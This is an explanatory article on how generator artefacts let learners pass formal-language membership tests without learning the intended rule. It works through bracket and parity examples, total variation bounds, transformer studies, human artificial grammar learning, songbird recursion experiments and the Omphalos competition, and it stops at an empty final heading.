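# Shortcut learning from generator artefacts in synthetic sequence tasks

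## Passing a membership test without learning the rule

In a synthetic sequence task, a computer program generates strings of symbols, some of which obey a rule and some of which break it, and a learner (a person, an animal or a neural network) has to tell the two kinds apart. Researchers like these tasks because the program can generate unlimited examples whose correct answers are known. But if the program also makes the rule-obeying strings differ from the others in some easily detected way, such as length, a learner can score well by using that difference without learning the rule.

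This section uses terms from formal language theory, the mathematical study of sets of strings. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) set them out for neural networks in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is any set of strings, which are called its members. The membership task is to decide whether an arbitrary string is a member. The intended rule is the rule that defines the language, which the test's designer wants the learner to acquire. Members serve as positive examples and non-members as negative examples, and the generator is the program that produces both.

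Languages differ in how much memory it takes to decide membership. A language is regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, reads the string once, moving between states as it goes, and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, two states are enough to recognise the language of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Context-free languages are a larger class that includes every regular language. Recognising one may also require a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. Correctly nested brackets are the standard example, since no fixed number of states can track brackets nested to any depth.

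Researchers train a network by showing it labelled strings, called the training set, and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of strings it has not seen, usually from the same generator. Length generalisation is a stricter test that requires correct answers on strings longer than any in training. Most of the experiments use one of three network designs. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers forward as its memory. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the memory keeps. A transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each position in the string draw information directly from other positions.

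### Rules that score well and are wrong

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms. It separates decision rules that work only on the training data from those that also work on new examples from the same source. A shortcut is a rule of the second kind that fails when the examples change systematically. The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with this layout well, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned to use position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures showed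 that shape was the intended criterion.

Shortcuts can be defined more precisely for string tasks because the designer has written down the intended rule. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the benchmark's examples but gives different answers from the intended rule on other strings. It often relies on a generator artefact, a statistical difference between positive and negative examples that results from how the program generated them, not from the intended rule alone.

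People also leave artefacts in data. For SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more (the hypotheses): one that had to be true given the first, one that might be, and one that could not be. A system is supposed to label each pair by comparing the two sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Workers often used words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, and their might-be-true sentences tended to be long. The strongest model that Gururangan and colleagues retrained on both sentences scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

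Language models that replace crowd workers also leave artefacts in the sentences they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that don't see the premise succeed on model-written pairs too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also do better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns. For SNLI itself, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for a contradiction.

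### Twenty brackets

In a small formal language, a shortcut's score can be calculated exactly. For example, a string of opening and closing brackets can be read from left to right with a running total that goes up by one at `(` and down by one at `)`. The string is balanced if the total ends at zero and never falls below zero on the way. Ending at zero only means that there are equally many of each bracket, and whether they nest correctly depends on the other condition.

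There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 bracket strings of length 20. Of these, 184,756 have exactly ten opening brackets, which is the number of ways to choose ten positions out of twenty. By a classical result (the Catalan numbers), one in eleven of those is balanced, which gives 184,756 / 11 = 16,796 balanced strings and leaves 1,031,780 non-members. Suppose a test consists half of balanced strings and half of random negatives, meaning non-members drawn without reference to any member. Here, every non-member is equally likely to be drawn.

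Consider the rule "accept if the string starts with `(` and ends with `)`". Every balanced string passes. Fixing two symbols leaves eighteen free, so 2^18 = 262,144 strings pass in all, and 262,144 − 16,796 = 245,348 of those are non-members. That is 23.8% of the non-members. The rule is right on all the positives and on 76.2% of the negatives, and (100 + 76.2) / 2 = 88.1%. The same steps give the other rows:

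| Rule | Strings that pass | Non-members that pass | As a share of all non-members | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with `(` | 524,288 | 507,492 | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Starts with `(` and ends with `)` | 262,144 | 245,348 | 23.8% | 88.1% |
| Equal numbers of each bracket | 184,756 | 167,960 | 16.3% | 91.9% |
| Both of the last two | 48,620 | 31,824 | 3.1% | 98.5% |

(The 48,620 in the bottom row is the number of ways to place the nine remaining opening brackets among the eighteen inner positions.)

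The combined rule scores 98.5% even though it ignores the order of the eighteen inner brackets, and nearly two thirds of all the strings it would accept are not balanced. The shortest unbalanced string it accepts is `())(()`. If the tester keeps the same members but draws the negatives only from the 31,824 non-members that satisfy both conditions, the rule accepts every string in the test and scores 50%.

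Even at length 40, the same calculation gives 94.0% for counting and 98.7% for the combined rule, so a test of length generalisation with random negatives would make both look better than they are.

One common remedy is to use near misses as negatives. A near miss is a non-member within a small edit distance of some member, meaning that one or a few single-symbol insertions, deletions or replacements turn one into the other. Any single edit to a balanced string of twenty brackets makes the counts unequal. A replacement leaves eleven against nine, and an insertion or deletion leaves eleven against ten or nine against ten. The counting rule therefore scores 100% on negatives one edit from a member, and any negatives that it wrongly accepts are at least two edits away. The rule about the two ends scores only 55% if the generator flips one bracket at a random position, because only two of the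 twenty positions are at the ends and the rule rejects just a tenth of the negatives. Near misses expose a shortcut when they share the feature it uses, and closeness to a member is only a rough stand-in for that.

### How much a feature gives away

The table is a special case of a general formula. A feature is anything one can compute from a string, such as its length, its number of opening brackets, or its first and last symbols taken together. Write P(v) for the share of positives in which the feature has the value v, and Q(v) for the share of negatives. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

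TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

with the sum over all values v. It is 0 when the feature behaves identically in the two classes and 1 when no value occurs in both. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives) that any classifier can reach from the feature alone is

(1 + TV) / 2.

A classifier that sees only v does best by guessing the class in which v is more common. When the classes are equally likely, its accuracy is then ½ Σ max(P(v), Q(v)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Summed over v, the half-sums add up to 1, because P and Q each sum to 1, and the half-differences add up to TV, so the accuracy is ½(1 + TV).

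*Mimic and Classify* (2018) already calls the identity folklore. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive it in terms of the lowest possible error, ½ − TV/2. In the bracket task, every member has ten opening brackets, as do 16.3% of random non-members. TV is therefore 1 − 0.163 = 0.837, and (1 + 0.837) / 2 gives the same 91.9%.

Tao and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. If a classifier has error rate R, TV must be at least 1 − 2R. They use this bound to measure how closely synthetic images resemble real ones, but it works equally well for auditing a benchmark. The auditor trains a feature-only baseline, a classifier that receives only a simple property such as length or symbol counts. If it scores 80% on fresh examples, the TV for that property is at least 0.6, give or take sampling error. Geirhos and colleagues recommend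 such baselines for the same reason. A high score shows that the benchmark has a shortcut, but a score of 50% doesn't show that it has none. The baseline may be a poor classifier, and even a good one tests only the properties it received.

### Parity, where partial reading earns nothing

The parity language consists of the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. If a generator draws strings of a fixed length uniformly, each symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Changing any one symbol changes the answer, so a rule that ignores even one symbol scores 50%, and any feature that ignores a symbol has a TV of zero. By contrast, a rule for brackets could score 88.1% by reading two symbols out of twenty.

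A learner also gets no partial credit for computing almost the right parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) uses the fact that the parities of different subsets of uniform bits are uncorrelated, so a learner that computes the parity of nineteen bits out of twenty does no better than chance. In formal language theory, parity is the simpler of the two languages because it is regular, while the bracket language is context-free. But in a test with random negatives, parity is harder, at least for a learner that relies on shortcuts.

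The immunity depends on the generator. If each symbol is 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, a rule that skips the last symbol and assumes it is 0 will be right about 90% of the time.

A task with no partial solutions also gives training nothing to build on. Training uses the gradient to adjust each weight, and *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) links the difficulty of learning parity to a gradient that carries very little information about the target unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. When Butoi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, the best of 40 transformers reached an accuracy of 0.60 on parity, while the best recurrent network and the best LSTM reached 1.00. A low score like the transformer's is hard to attribute to a failed shortcut, but it could mean either that the network cannot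 represent the rule or that training fails to find it.

### Why a held-out test stays silent

A held-out test catches memorisation, because a learner that has only stored its training strings will fail on new ones. But a shortcut exploits the distribution that the training strings come from, so it also works on test strings from the same distribution. The combined bracket rule has an expected accuracy of 98.5% on both the training set and the test set. On a test of 1,000 strings it would make about 15 errors, all from accepting non-members, and a bigger test would only measure the 98.5% more precisely.

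A learner that scores 99.9% on a large test of this kind is not using the combined rule alone, but it may be using a slightly more elaborate one.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task on which a shortcut would make no errors. Their generator produced bracket strings of even length up to 40. It made negatives by choosing each bracket independently and discarding any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting and nesting agreed on every string in the training and held-out sets. They trained 270 small transformers, all of which reached at least 99% on held-out strings. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as counting would. Three rejected every string, as nesting requires, and 28 (including those three) rejected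 at least 90%. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could move a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points, even though every network scored at least 99% on the held-out set.

Eighteen of the networks classified the new strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with `(`. That rule is right on every positive but only half the negatives, so it would have scored about 75% on the held-out test. These networks scored at least 99% there, so they must have been doing something else on that test. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the network learned to suppress it on familiar strings but it returns on unfamiliar ones. All eighteen had a single layer and had trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused mechanisms.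 Test designers therefore can't always use a network's behaviour on specially chosen strings to work out how it achieved its original score.

Li and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case in which no negative strings contradict the counting rule. Among ordinary random negatives of length 20, 16.3% contradict it, so a network trained on them would see many counterexamples. The experiment shows what can happen without these counterexamples, but gives little evidence of how often benchmarks made in good faith lack them.

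In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the mix of training strings for the same task, still using only strings on which counting and nesting agree. On the original mix, 100 newly trained networks rejected an average of 31.0% of the badly nested strings. When Wang and Murfet added negatives that were balanced except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks ended up counting. Each of these negatives is one flipped bracket away from a member, but counting always rejects such near misses. Adding negatives with nearly equal counts and a running total that spends more time below zero than above it raised the average to 49.7%.

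Wang and Murfet had predicted both shifts from the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights. They expected training to favour the solution with the lower coefficient. As intended, the surplus-bracket strings raised the coefficient for nesting and left it unchanged for counting. The other set was meant to raise it for counting, but instead lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. The shift predicted for that set therefore occurred, but not through the change in the coefficient that Wang and Murfet had intended.

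### Three sources of leakage

An easy difference between the classes can come from the choice of negatives, the sampling of positives, or the rule itself. Distinguishing these sources is useful because fixing one may not fix the others.

The most familiar source of shortcuts is the choice of negatives. Butoi and colleagues remark that for many languages uniformly random strings look so unlike members that the task becomes "too easy". The difference may have nothing to do with the rule. If a program draws its positives at length 20 and its negatives at anything from 10 to 30, length alone is enough to classify most strings. Matching the negatives to the positives on that feature removes the shortcut, but it can make another feature more predictive. If a tester keeps only negatives with equal numbers of each bracket, the accuracy of counting drops from 91.9% to 50%, while the accuracy of checking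 only the two ends rises from 88.1% to 90.5%, because badly nested strings with equal counts are more likely than other non-members to start or end with the wrong bracket. Gururangan and colleagues saw the same danger in SNLI, where deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that the pair is *not* a contradiction.

Leakage through the sampling of positives is harder to notice, because every positive is a member. Butoi and colleagues ask that the generator give every member in the chosen range of lengths some chance of appearing, which still allows some members to appear far more often than others. Their own method for regular languages is a random walk through the automaton, conditioned on the desired length. At each state, the walk chooses with equal probability among the available moves, which include stopping if the state is accepting. This causes a leak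 even in parity, the one language that seemed safe. In its two-state automaton, the "even" state offers two moves and the "odd" state three, so each move has probability ½ from the even state and ⅓ from the odd state, and strings that spend more steps in the even state appear more often. At length three, the members 001, 010, 111 and 100 appear 36%, 24%, 24% and 16% of the time, so their last symbol is 1 in 60% of cases, compared with 50% for uniformly drawn non-members. A rule that reads only the last symbol therefore scores 55% instead of 50%, and the figure is the same at every greater length. The leak is small, and making negatives from members would shrink it.

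Some differences remain even when the program samples each class uniformly. In the bracket table, every member of length 20 was equally likely, as was every non-member, and counting still scored 91.9%. Sampling the positives differently cannot change this, because the rule requires equal counts. Harder computational problems have similar statistics. For example, the size of a logic puzzle can help predict whether it has a solution. A tester can hide the difference by using only negatives with equal counts, but the test then covers only 16.3% of non-members. A learner that counts is not obviously doing anything wrong, either. For a random string of twenty brackets, an equal count raises the probability of balance from 1.6% to 9.1%, and an unequal count rules it out.

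## People and songbirds judging strings from artificial grammars

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published an experiment in which people memorised strings of letters from an invented language, believing that this was only a memory exercise. He then told them that the strings had followed a set of rules, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical ones, which obeyed the rules, and non-grammatical ones. Most people do better than chance on such tests, although they can say very little about the rules. Reber concluded that people unconsciously extract the abstract structure of the grammar, and his design, called artificial grammar learning, became a standard way of studying learning without awareness. Researchers have disputed ever since whether a score above chance shows any knowledge of the grammar.

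### A grammar with fourteen letter pairs

The rules in these experiments form a small finite automaton with a letter on each transition. A string is grammatical if its letters trace a path from the start state to a state where stopping is allowed. Many experiments have used the automaton below, sometimes with other letters.

| State | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| Start | M to state 1, V to state 3 |
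| 1 | T back to state 1, V to state 2 |
| 2 | R to state 3, T and stop, or stop |
| 3 | X to state 4 |
| 4 | T to state 1, V to state 2, R to state 5, M and stop, or stop |
| 5 | R back to state 5, M and stop, or stop |

MTVRX is grammatical, for example, because M leads to state 1, T stays there, V leads to state 2, R to state 3 and X to state 4. VXX is ungrammatical because X always leads to state 4, where another X cannot follow, so the pair XX never occurs in a grammatical string. Five letters can form 25 ordered pairs, and this grammar produces only 14 of them. Somebody who has noticed which pairs occur can reject VXX without knowing about states or paths.

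The usual test for this grammar has 25 grammatical and 25 non-grammatical strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, pointed out that knowing the permitted pairs and the permitted first letters is enough to classify every string except VRRRM, a non-grammatical string whose pairs and first letter are all permitted. That shortcut would score 49 out of 50, or 98%. People's scores on these materials have ranged from about 60% to 80%, according to Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, so even an incomplete memory for pairs could account for them.

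### Whole strings or fragments

John Vokey and Lee Brooks suspected that people compare each new string with particular strings they remember. In 1992 they reported experiments that varied the similarity and grammaticality of test strings independently. A "similar" string differed from some study string by a single letter, a "dissimilar" one by more, and each kind included both grammatical and non-grammatical strings. People were more likely to accept a string if it was similar, and also if it was grammatical. Vokey and Brooks thought that memory for whole strings might also explain much of the effect of grammaticality, if people pool several remembered strings when they judge a new one.

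Perruchet and Pacteau tested whether knowledge of letter pairs could explain how people judge strings. In their first experiment, 59 students spent ten minutes studying 20 grammatical strings, while 30 others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings, with each pair appearing about as often as in the originals. The pairs group never saw a complete string, so it had no chance to learn the grammar. It scored 57.2% on the full test, against 63.3% and 60.2% for the two groups that had studied strings, one with instructions to look for rules and one without. The instructions made no reliable difference. However, some test strings were wrong only in their first letter, which a list of pairs cannot reveal. Without those strings, the pairs group scored 61.0% and the students who had studied strings scored 59.3%.

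The second experiment tested whether people had learned more than which pairs of letters are legal. Half of the non-grammatical strings contained a pair that the grammar never produces, as in VXX. The rest used only legal pairs but had one in the wrong place. In VRX, for example, VR and RX both occur in grammatical strings, but a string that starts with V must continue with X. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of non-grammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing gives zero. The scores were 19.6 for strings with an illegal pair and 7.0 for strings with a misplaced one, or balanced accuracies of 59.8% and 53.5%. People who had studied scrambled strings scored about zero on both. So the students had learned a little about position, and most of it seemed to concern the first pair in the string.

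In a third experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau asked other students which of the 25 possible pairs they had seen. For each student, they then simulated a judge who rejects any string containing a pair the student did not recognise. On the standard test, without the strings that had a wrong first letter, the simulated judges scored 18.9 on the same scale and real people scored 17.2.

Reber also had evidence from an anagram task he ran with Selma Lewis in 1977. People studied some of a grammar's strings and then rearranged scrambled letters into new grammatical ones. The frequency of each letter pair in their solutions correlated at 0.72 with its frequency in the whole language, but at only 0.04 with its frequency in the strings they had studied. That looks like knowledge of the grammar beyond the examples. Perruchet and Pacteau objected that the scrambled letters came from strings that people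 had not studied, which made solutions more likely to contain pairs that were rare during study. In *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau later reproduced the pattern with people who had studied only letter pairs.

Perruchet (1994) argued that fragments could also explain the results of Vokey and Brooks. A test string that differs from a study string by one letter shares most of its two- and three-letter fragments with it, and grammatical strings share more fragments with the study set than non-grammatical ones do. Deciding between the accounts required test strings whose grammaticality was not correlated with the number of fragments they shared with the study set.

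### Balancing chunk strength

Knowlton and Squire (1996) built such a test in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*. They used a measure called chunk strength, which is the average number of times a test string's two- and three-letter fragments occurred in the study strings.

Their study set had 23 strings from a different grammar, which used the letters J, T, V and X. The grammatical test string VXJ contains VX, which occurred 12 times in the study set, and XJ and VXJ itself, which occurred 8 times each, so its chunk strength is (12 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 9.3. The non-grammatical string XJJ contains XJ (8 times), JJ (8) and XJJ (5), so its chunk strength is (8 + 8 + 5) / 3 = 7.0. XJJ breaks the rules only because no grammatical string begins with XJ.

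In an ordinary test, non-grammatical strings have lower chunk strength than grammatical ones because many of their fragments never appeared during study. Knowlton and Squire chose 16 grammatical and 16 non-grammatical strings with nearly equal average chunk strength (7.2 and 7.0). Each set had eight high-strength and eight low-strength strings, so some non-grammatical strings were more familiar than some grammatical ones. For example, XXV, which is non-grammatical only because it ends too soon, had a chunk strength of 12.3, while the grammatical VTV had 5.0.

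In an earlier experiment Knowlton and Squire had equalised chunk strength between similar and dissimilar strings, and the effect of similarity to whole study strings had disappeared. The effect of grammaticality did not disappear in the new one. Eighteen people with normal memory accepted 63.5% of the grammatical strings and 41.5% of the non-grammatical ones, which makes an accuracy of 61.0%. Their acceptance rates in the four groups were:

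| | High chunk strength | Low chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Non-grammatical | 54.9% | 28.1% |

Knowlton and Squire concluded that people use both abstract rules and fragments. The table gives some reason to doubt that people use the rules, since the gap in acceptance between grammatical and non-grammatical strings is 34 percentage points when chunk strength is low and only 10 when it is high. Knowlton and Squire also divided the non-grammatical strings by type of error. When chunk strength was high and the error was a legal fragment in the wrong place, people accepted 60.0% of the strings, nearly the same rate as for grammatical strings.

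Because chunk strength is an average, a string with several very common fragments and one that never occurred can score the same as a string of moderately common ones. In the published materials, seven of the 16 non-grammatical strings contain a letter pair that is absent from the study set, and none of the grammatical strings does. A judge who rejected only the strings with an unseen pair would get 23 of the 32 right without knowing the grammar, or 71.9%, well above the 61.0% that people achieved. Balancing the strings did rule out average fragment frequency as an explanation, but people's remaining accuracy could still come from noticing unfamiliar fragments.

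Eleven patients with amnesia produced almost the same results, accepting 62.5% of the grammatical and 43.8% of the non-grammatical strings. In a separate test, nine of them were worse than people with normal memory at recognising which fragments had appeared in the strings they studied (57.7% correct against 67.4%). This is evidence against Perruchet and Pacteau's further claim that people are conscious of the fragments they use, but it does not establish what people use to judge the strings.

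### New letters, and what transfers

The best argument for abstract knowledge comes from changing the alphabet. If people study strings of J, T, V and X, and the test strings follow the same grammar in H, N, P and S, no studied fragment appears in the test. Knowledge of the underlying structure should still help, even though memory for fragments such as VX should not. Knowlton and Squire tested this with four grammars. People with normal memory scored 59.9% on one pair of grammars and 65.5% on the other with the same letters, and 56.1% and 60.7% with new letters. Amnesic patients also scored above chance with new letters.

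One of Redington and Chater's two replies was that 50% may be the wrong baseline. Non-grammatical strings can look odd beside the others in the test, and people may notice this during the test. Of the five studies they found with untrained control groups, two reported controls reliably above chance, at 56% and 57%. Scores with new letters typically fall between 55% and 60%, so an experiment without an untrained group, such as Knowlton and Squire's, is hard to interpret. Still, some better-controlled experiments do show transfer, and Redington and Chater accepted that the effect is real. In one by St. John and Shanks, people tested on new letters scored 59% and controls 51%. In another, by Altmann and colleagues, people who had studied letter strings scored 56% on sequences of musical tones, and controls 49%.

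Their other reply was that transfer doesn't require people to learn abstract rules during study. They wrote simple programs that store fragments of the study strings in the original letters and translate only at the test. Such a program accepts a new string if it can consistently replace each new letter with an old one so that only stored fragments remain. If the stored pairs are VX and XV, the program accepts BFBF, because replacing B with V and F with X gives VXVX. It rejects BFFB, because every replacement leaves a doubled letter in the middle and neither stored pair is a double.

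Storing only pairs was seldom enough, and most programs that did so scored at or near 50% on new letters. That fits an experiment by Gomez and Schvaneveldt, in which people who had studied whole strings transferred to new letters and people who had studied isolated pairs did not. People must therefore learn more than the pairs that explained Perruchet and Pacteau's results. A program that stored three-letter fragments and marked the beginnings and ends of strings did much better. On the strings from experiments by Brooks and Vokey, by St. John and Shanks, and by Altmann and colleagues, it scored 67%, 72% and 66%, compared with people's 56%, 59% and 55%. On one set, however, from the last of Altmann and colleagues' experiments, people scored 65% and none of the fifteen programs passed 61%.

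These programs remember every fragment perfectly and search every possible translation, so they are not realistic models of a person. Redington and Chater meant them to show that stored fragments contain enough information for transfer. Perruchet and Pacteau had made a related point in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, a reply to Reber. They argued that any abstraction may take place during the transfer test, while people are consciously working on the problem.

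Even knowledge that is abstract from the start, in that it doesn't depend on particular letters, can fall far short of the grammar. In the standard materials, the first two letters of a grammatical string always differ, whichever alphabet is used. A person who knew only this, and rejected only strings that began with a double letter, would score 58% with old letters or new. Knowlton and Squire suggest that people probably transfer something similar, a set of rules about where letters may repeat or alternate.

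### Starlings and a recursive pattern

Experiments with animals have usually compared two patterns built from two classes of sound, A and B. In the first, (AB)ⁿ, the two classes alternate, as in ABAB or ABABAB, and a finite automaton can recognise the pattern. In the second, AⁿBⁿ, a run of As precedes an equally long run of Bs, as in AABB or AAABBB. One can build this pattern recursively by inserting an AB pair into the middle of another, and like the language of balanced brackets, it is context-free but not regular. Fitch and Hauser played both patterns to cotton-top tamarins, using syllables in female and male voices. *Structured Sequence Learning* recounts that people noticed violations of either pattern, while the monkeys noticed only violations of the alternating one.

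In 2006 Timothy Gentner and colleagues reported, in *Recursive Syntactic Pattern Learning by Songbirds*, that European starlings could do what the tamarins had not. The sounds came from starling song, with rattles as the As and warbles as the Bs. Over thousands of rewarded trials, the birds learned to respond to one of two patterns, AABB or ABAB, and not to the other. They then classified new sequences correctly, including longer ones, and rejected sequences that fitted neither pattern. Gentner and colleagues concluded that starlings can recognise a recursive, context-free grammar, an ability that some linguists had considered unique to humans.

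Telling AABB from ABAB does not require recursion, though. Many simpler rules separate the two perfectly, and a tester can distinguish these rules only with probe strings that the rules classify differently. The next table applies six rules to four possible probes.

| Rule for accepting a string | AABB | ABAB | AAAA | BBBB | ABBA | AAAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with two As | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
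| Ends with two Bs | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Has two sounds of one class in a row | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never has an A right after a B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Some As, then some Bs | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Some As, then equally many Bs | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Only the last row matches the intended rule, and even an animal that gives those answers need not be using recursion. It may be counting the As and Bs, or comparing two small quantities at a glance, as Michael Corballis suggested for the starlings. Success on short strings also cannot establish that a learner has a context-free grammar. If the longest string has four As and four Bs, the pattern includes just four strings, AB, AABB, AAABBB and AAAABBBB, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite list. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal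 language theory*, complain that research in this field has conflated hierarchy, dependency, complexity and recursion.

### What the zebra finches did

Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues repeated the task with eight zebra finches in *Simple Rules Can Explain Discrimination of Putative Recursive Syntactic Structures by a Songbird Species* (2009). The finches learned to distinguish the two patterns. Like the starlings, they could still do so with new sounds, as long as these came from classes they already knew. But a bird can pass that test by treating each new sound as a familiar one of the same kind and applying whatever it learned about the familiar ones.

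Van Heijningen and colleagues therefore tested the birds on new strings that kept the AABB and ABAB patterns but used kinds of song element that had not appeared in training. This is equivalent to changing the alphabet in an experiment with people. Seven of the eight birds failed, apparently because they had learned about the sounds rather than their arrangement.

The eighth bird passed the test with new sounds, so it must have learned something about structure that did not depend on particular sounds. Van Heijningen and colleagues then gave the birds more probe strings, for which recursive and simpler rules call for different responses. Simpler rules could explain the responses of all the birds, including this one. This bird resembles a person who has noticed that grammatical strings never begin with a double letter. The researchers needed differently arranged strings, not just new sounds,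 to test which pattern it had learned.

The finches show that a songbird can learn the discrimination and extend it to new examples of familiar sounds without any recursive rule. The starlings' success on the same kind of test is therefore much weaker evidence that they learned such a rule, although the species may differ, so the finches cannot settle how the starlings did it. The same objection applies to human results. *Preliminary Experiments on Human Sensitivity to Rhythmic Structure in a Grammar with Recursive Self-Similarity* notes that people may solve AⁿBⁿ by counting and matching the As and Bs, and *Exploring the neurobiology of Merge at a basic level* adds detecting repetition or symmetry as possible strategies.

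Counting is not enough if each A has its own partner among the Bs, so that A₁A₂ must continue with B₂B₁, just as two kinds of nested bracket must close in the right order. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* uses this kind of structure but has the birds produce sequences instead of judging them. In an experiment by Rey and colleagues, which *Structured Sequence Learning* also describes, baboons learned which symbols formed pairs. When they then saw A₁ followed by A₂ and had to choose the partners, they most often picked B₂ and then B₁. This order matches one pair nested inside another, but a baboon could produce it by responding first to the symbol it saw last, which is freshest in memory, and then to the earlier one.

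## The Omphalos grammar-learning competition

In the artificial grammar experiments, someone who knew only the permitted letter pairs and first letters could have sorted 49 of the 50 test strings correctly. The 2004 Omphalos competition was stricter, requiring computer programs to label every test string correctly. Programs that looked only at short runs of letters still solved some of the problems, so the organisers changed how they made the test strings.

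### How the contest worked

Brad Starkie, François Coste and Menno van Zaanen ran Omphalos for the 2004 conference on grammatical inference, the study of algorithms that learn grammars from examples. An earlier contest, Abbadingo, had dealt with regular languages. *The Omphalos Context-Free Language Learning Competition* (Starkie, Coste and van Zaanen, 2005) describes the organisers' aims as encouraging better algorithms for context-free languages and finding out how good the existing ones were.

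A context-free grammar is a set of replacement rules. For example, the rules S → aSb and S → ab generate every string of n a's followed by n b's, the pattern from the starling experiments. Using the first rule twice and then the second turns S into aSb, then aaSbb, and finally aaabbb. The Omphalos grammars were much larger, and the organisers kept them secret. Competitors downloaded training strings and unlabelled test strings, decided which test strings the hidden grammar could generate, and submitted their labels through a web form. *Learning deterministic context free grammars* (Clark, 2007), the winner's account, explains that the reply indicated only whether the whole set of labels was right. Competitors could submit up to ten times a day.

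According to the Omphalos website, the organisers first worked out a characteristic set for each grammar, a small set of examples meant to be enough to identify it. They then generated positives from the grammar with a program called GenRGenS, and generated other strings at random, up to four symbols longer than the longest string in the characteristic set. They parsed each random string to check whether the grammar could produce it, and labelled it accordingly. They shuffled all the strings and divided them into training and test sets, ensuring that the training set contained a characteristic set and was 10 to 20 times as large as that set. In problems 2, 4 and 6 they removed the negatives from the training set.

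Parsing made the labels reliable but did not make the negatives hard to tell from the positives. A random string is very unlikely to obey a large grammar, so nearly all the random strings would have been negatives. The organisers shuffled the data before dividing it, so any easy difference between the classes was the same in the training and test sets.

The organisers ranked the problems by estimating how much work a brute-force search for each grammar would take. The base-2 logarithm of the estimate is about 2,220 for a grammar of balanced brackets and 712 million for the lowest-rated Omphalos problem. These figures measure the difficulty of finding the grammar, but competitors did not have to submit one. In *Call for participation*, van Zaanen (2004) asked them to infer a model of each language, "such as a grammar", and use it to label new sentences. A program that could label the strings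 without finding the grammar avoided the search.

### Labelling strings without a grammar

An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring symbols, so the letter pairs in the previous section are 2-grams. In its simplest form, an n-gram classifier lists every n-gram in the positive training strings and rejects any test string that contains one not on the list. It can also treat the beginning and end of a string as extra symbols to learn how members start and finish. It needs no negative examples, but it does not capture dependencies between distant parts of a string.

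This works well against random negatives because a long random string contains many pairs, any of which could be forbidden. Suppose a language has ten letters and, in its members, only three of them can follow any given letter. Each pair in a random string then has a 0.3 chance of being permitted, so the chance that all 19 pairs in a 20-letter string are permitted is 0.3¹⁹, or about one in nine billion. Even among five-letter random strings, only about 0.8% (0.3⁴) contain no forbidden pair.

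The classifier can also fail by rejecting a member that contains an n-gram missing from the training set. Ten letters make 100 possible pairs and 1,000 possible triples, so a small training set might include every permitted pair and still miss some permitted triples. Using longer n-grams rules out more negatives but requires more training strings. Under the Omphalos rules, wrongly rejecting even one member meant failure. An n-gram classifier would therefore work much better on some grammars than on others.

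Clark reports that a simple n-gram classifier solved "some of the small data sets", meaning problems with the original, smaller test sets, but doesn't say which or how many. Simple search algorithms could solve only the smallest problem. The contest opened on 15 February, and van Zaanen (2004) announced in *OMPHALOS Grammatical Inference Competition* that competitors had solved five of the first six problems by 27 April. The announcement presented these solutions as a sign that the task was not impossible, and the organisers added four harder problems. Competitors may have learned the grammar for some of the five solved problems, but the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

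### Negatives from regular approximations

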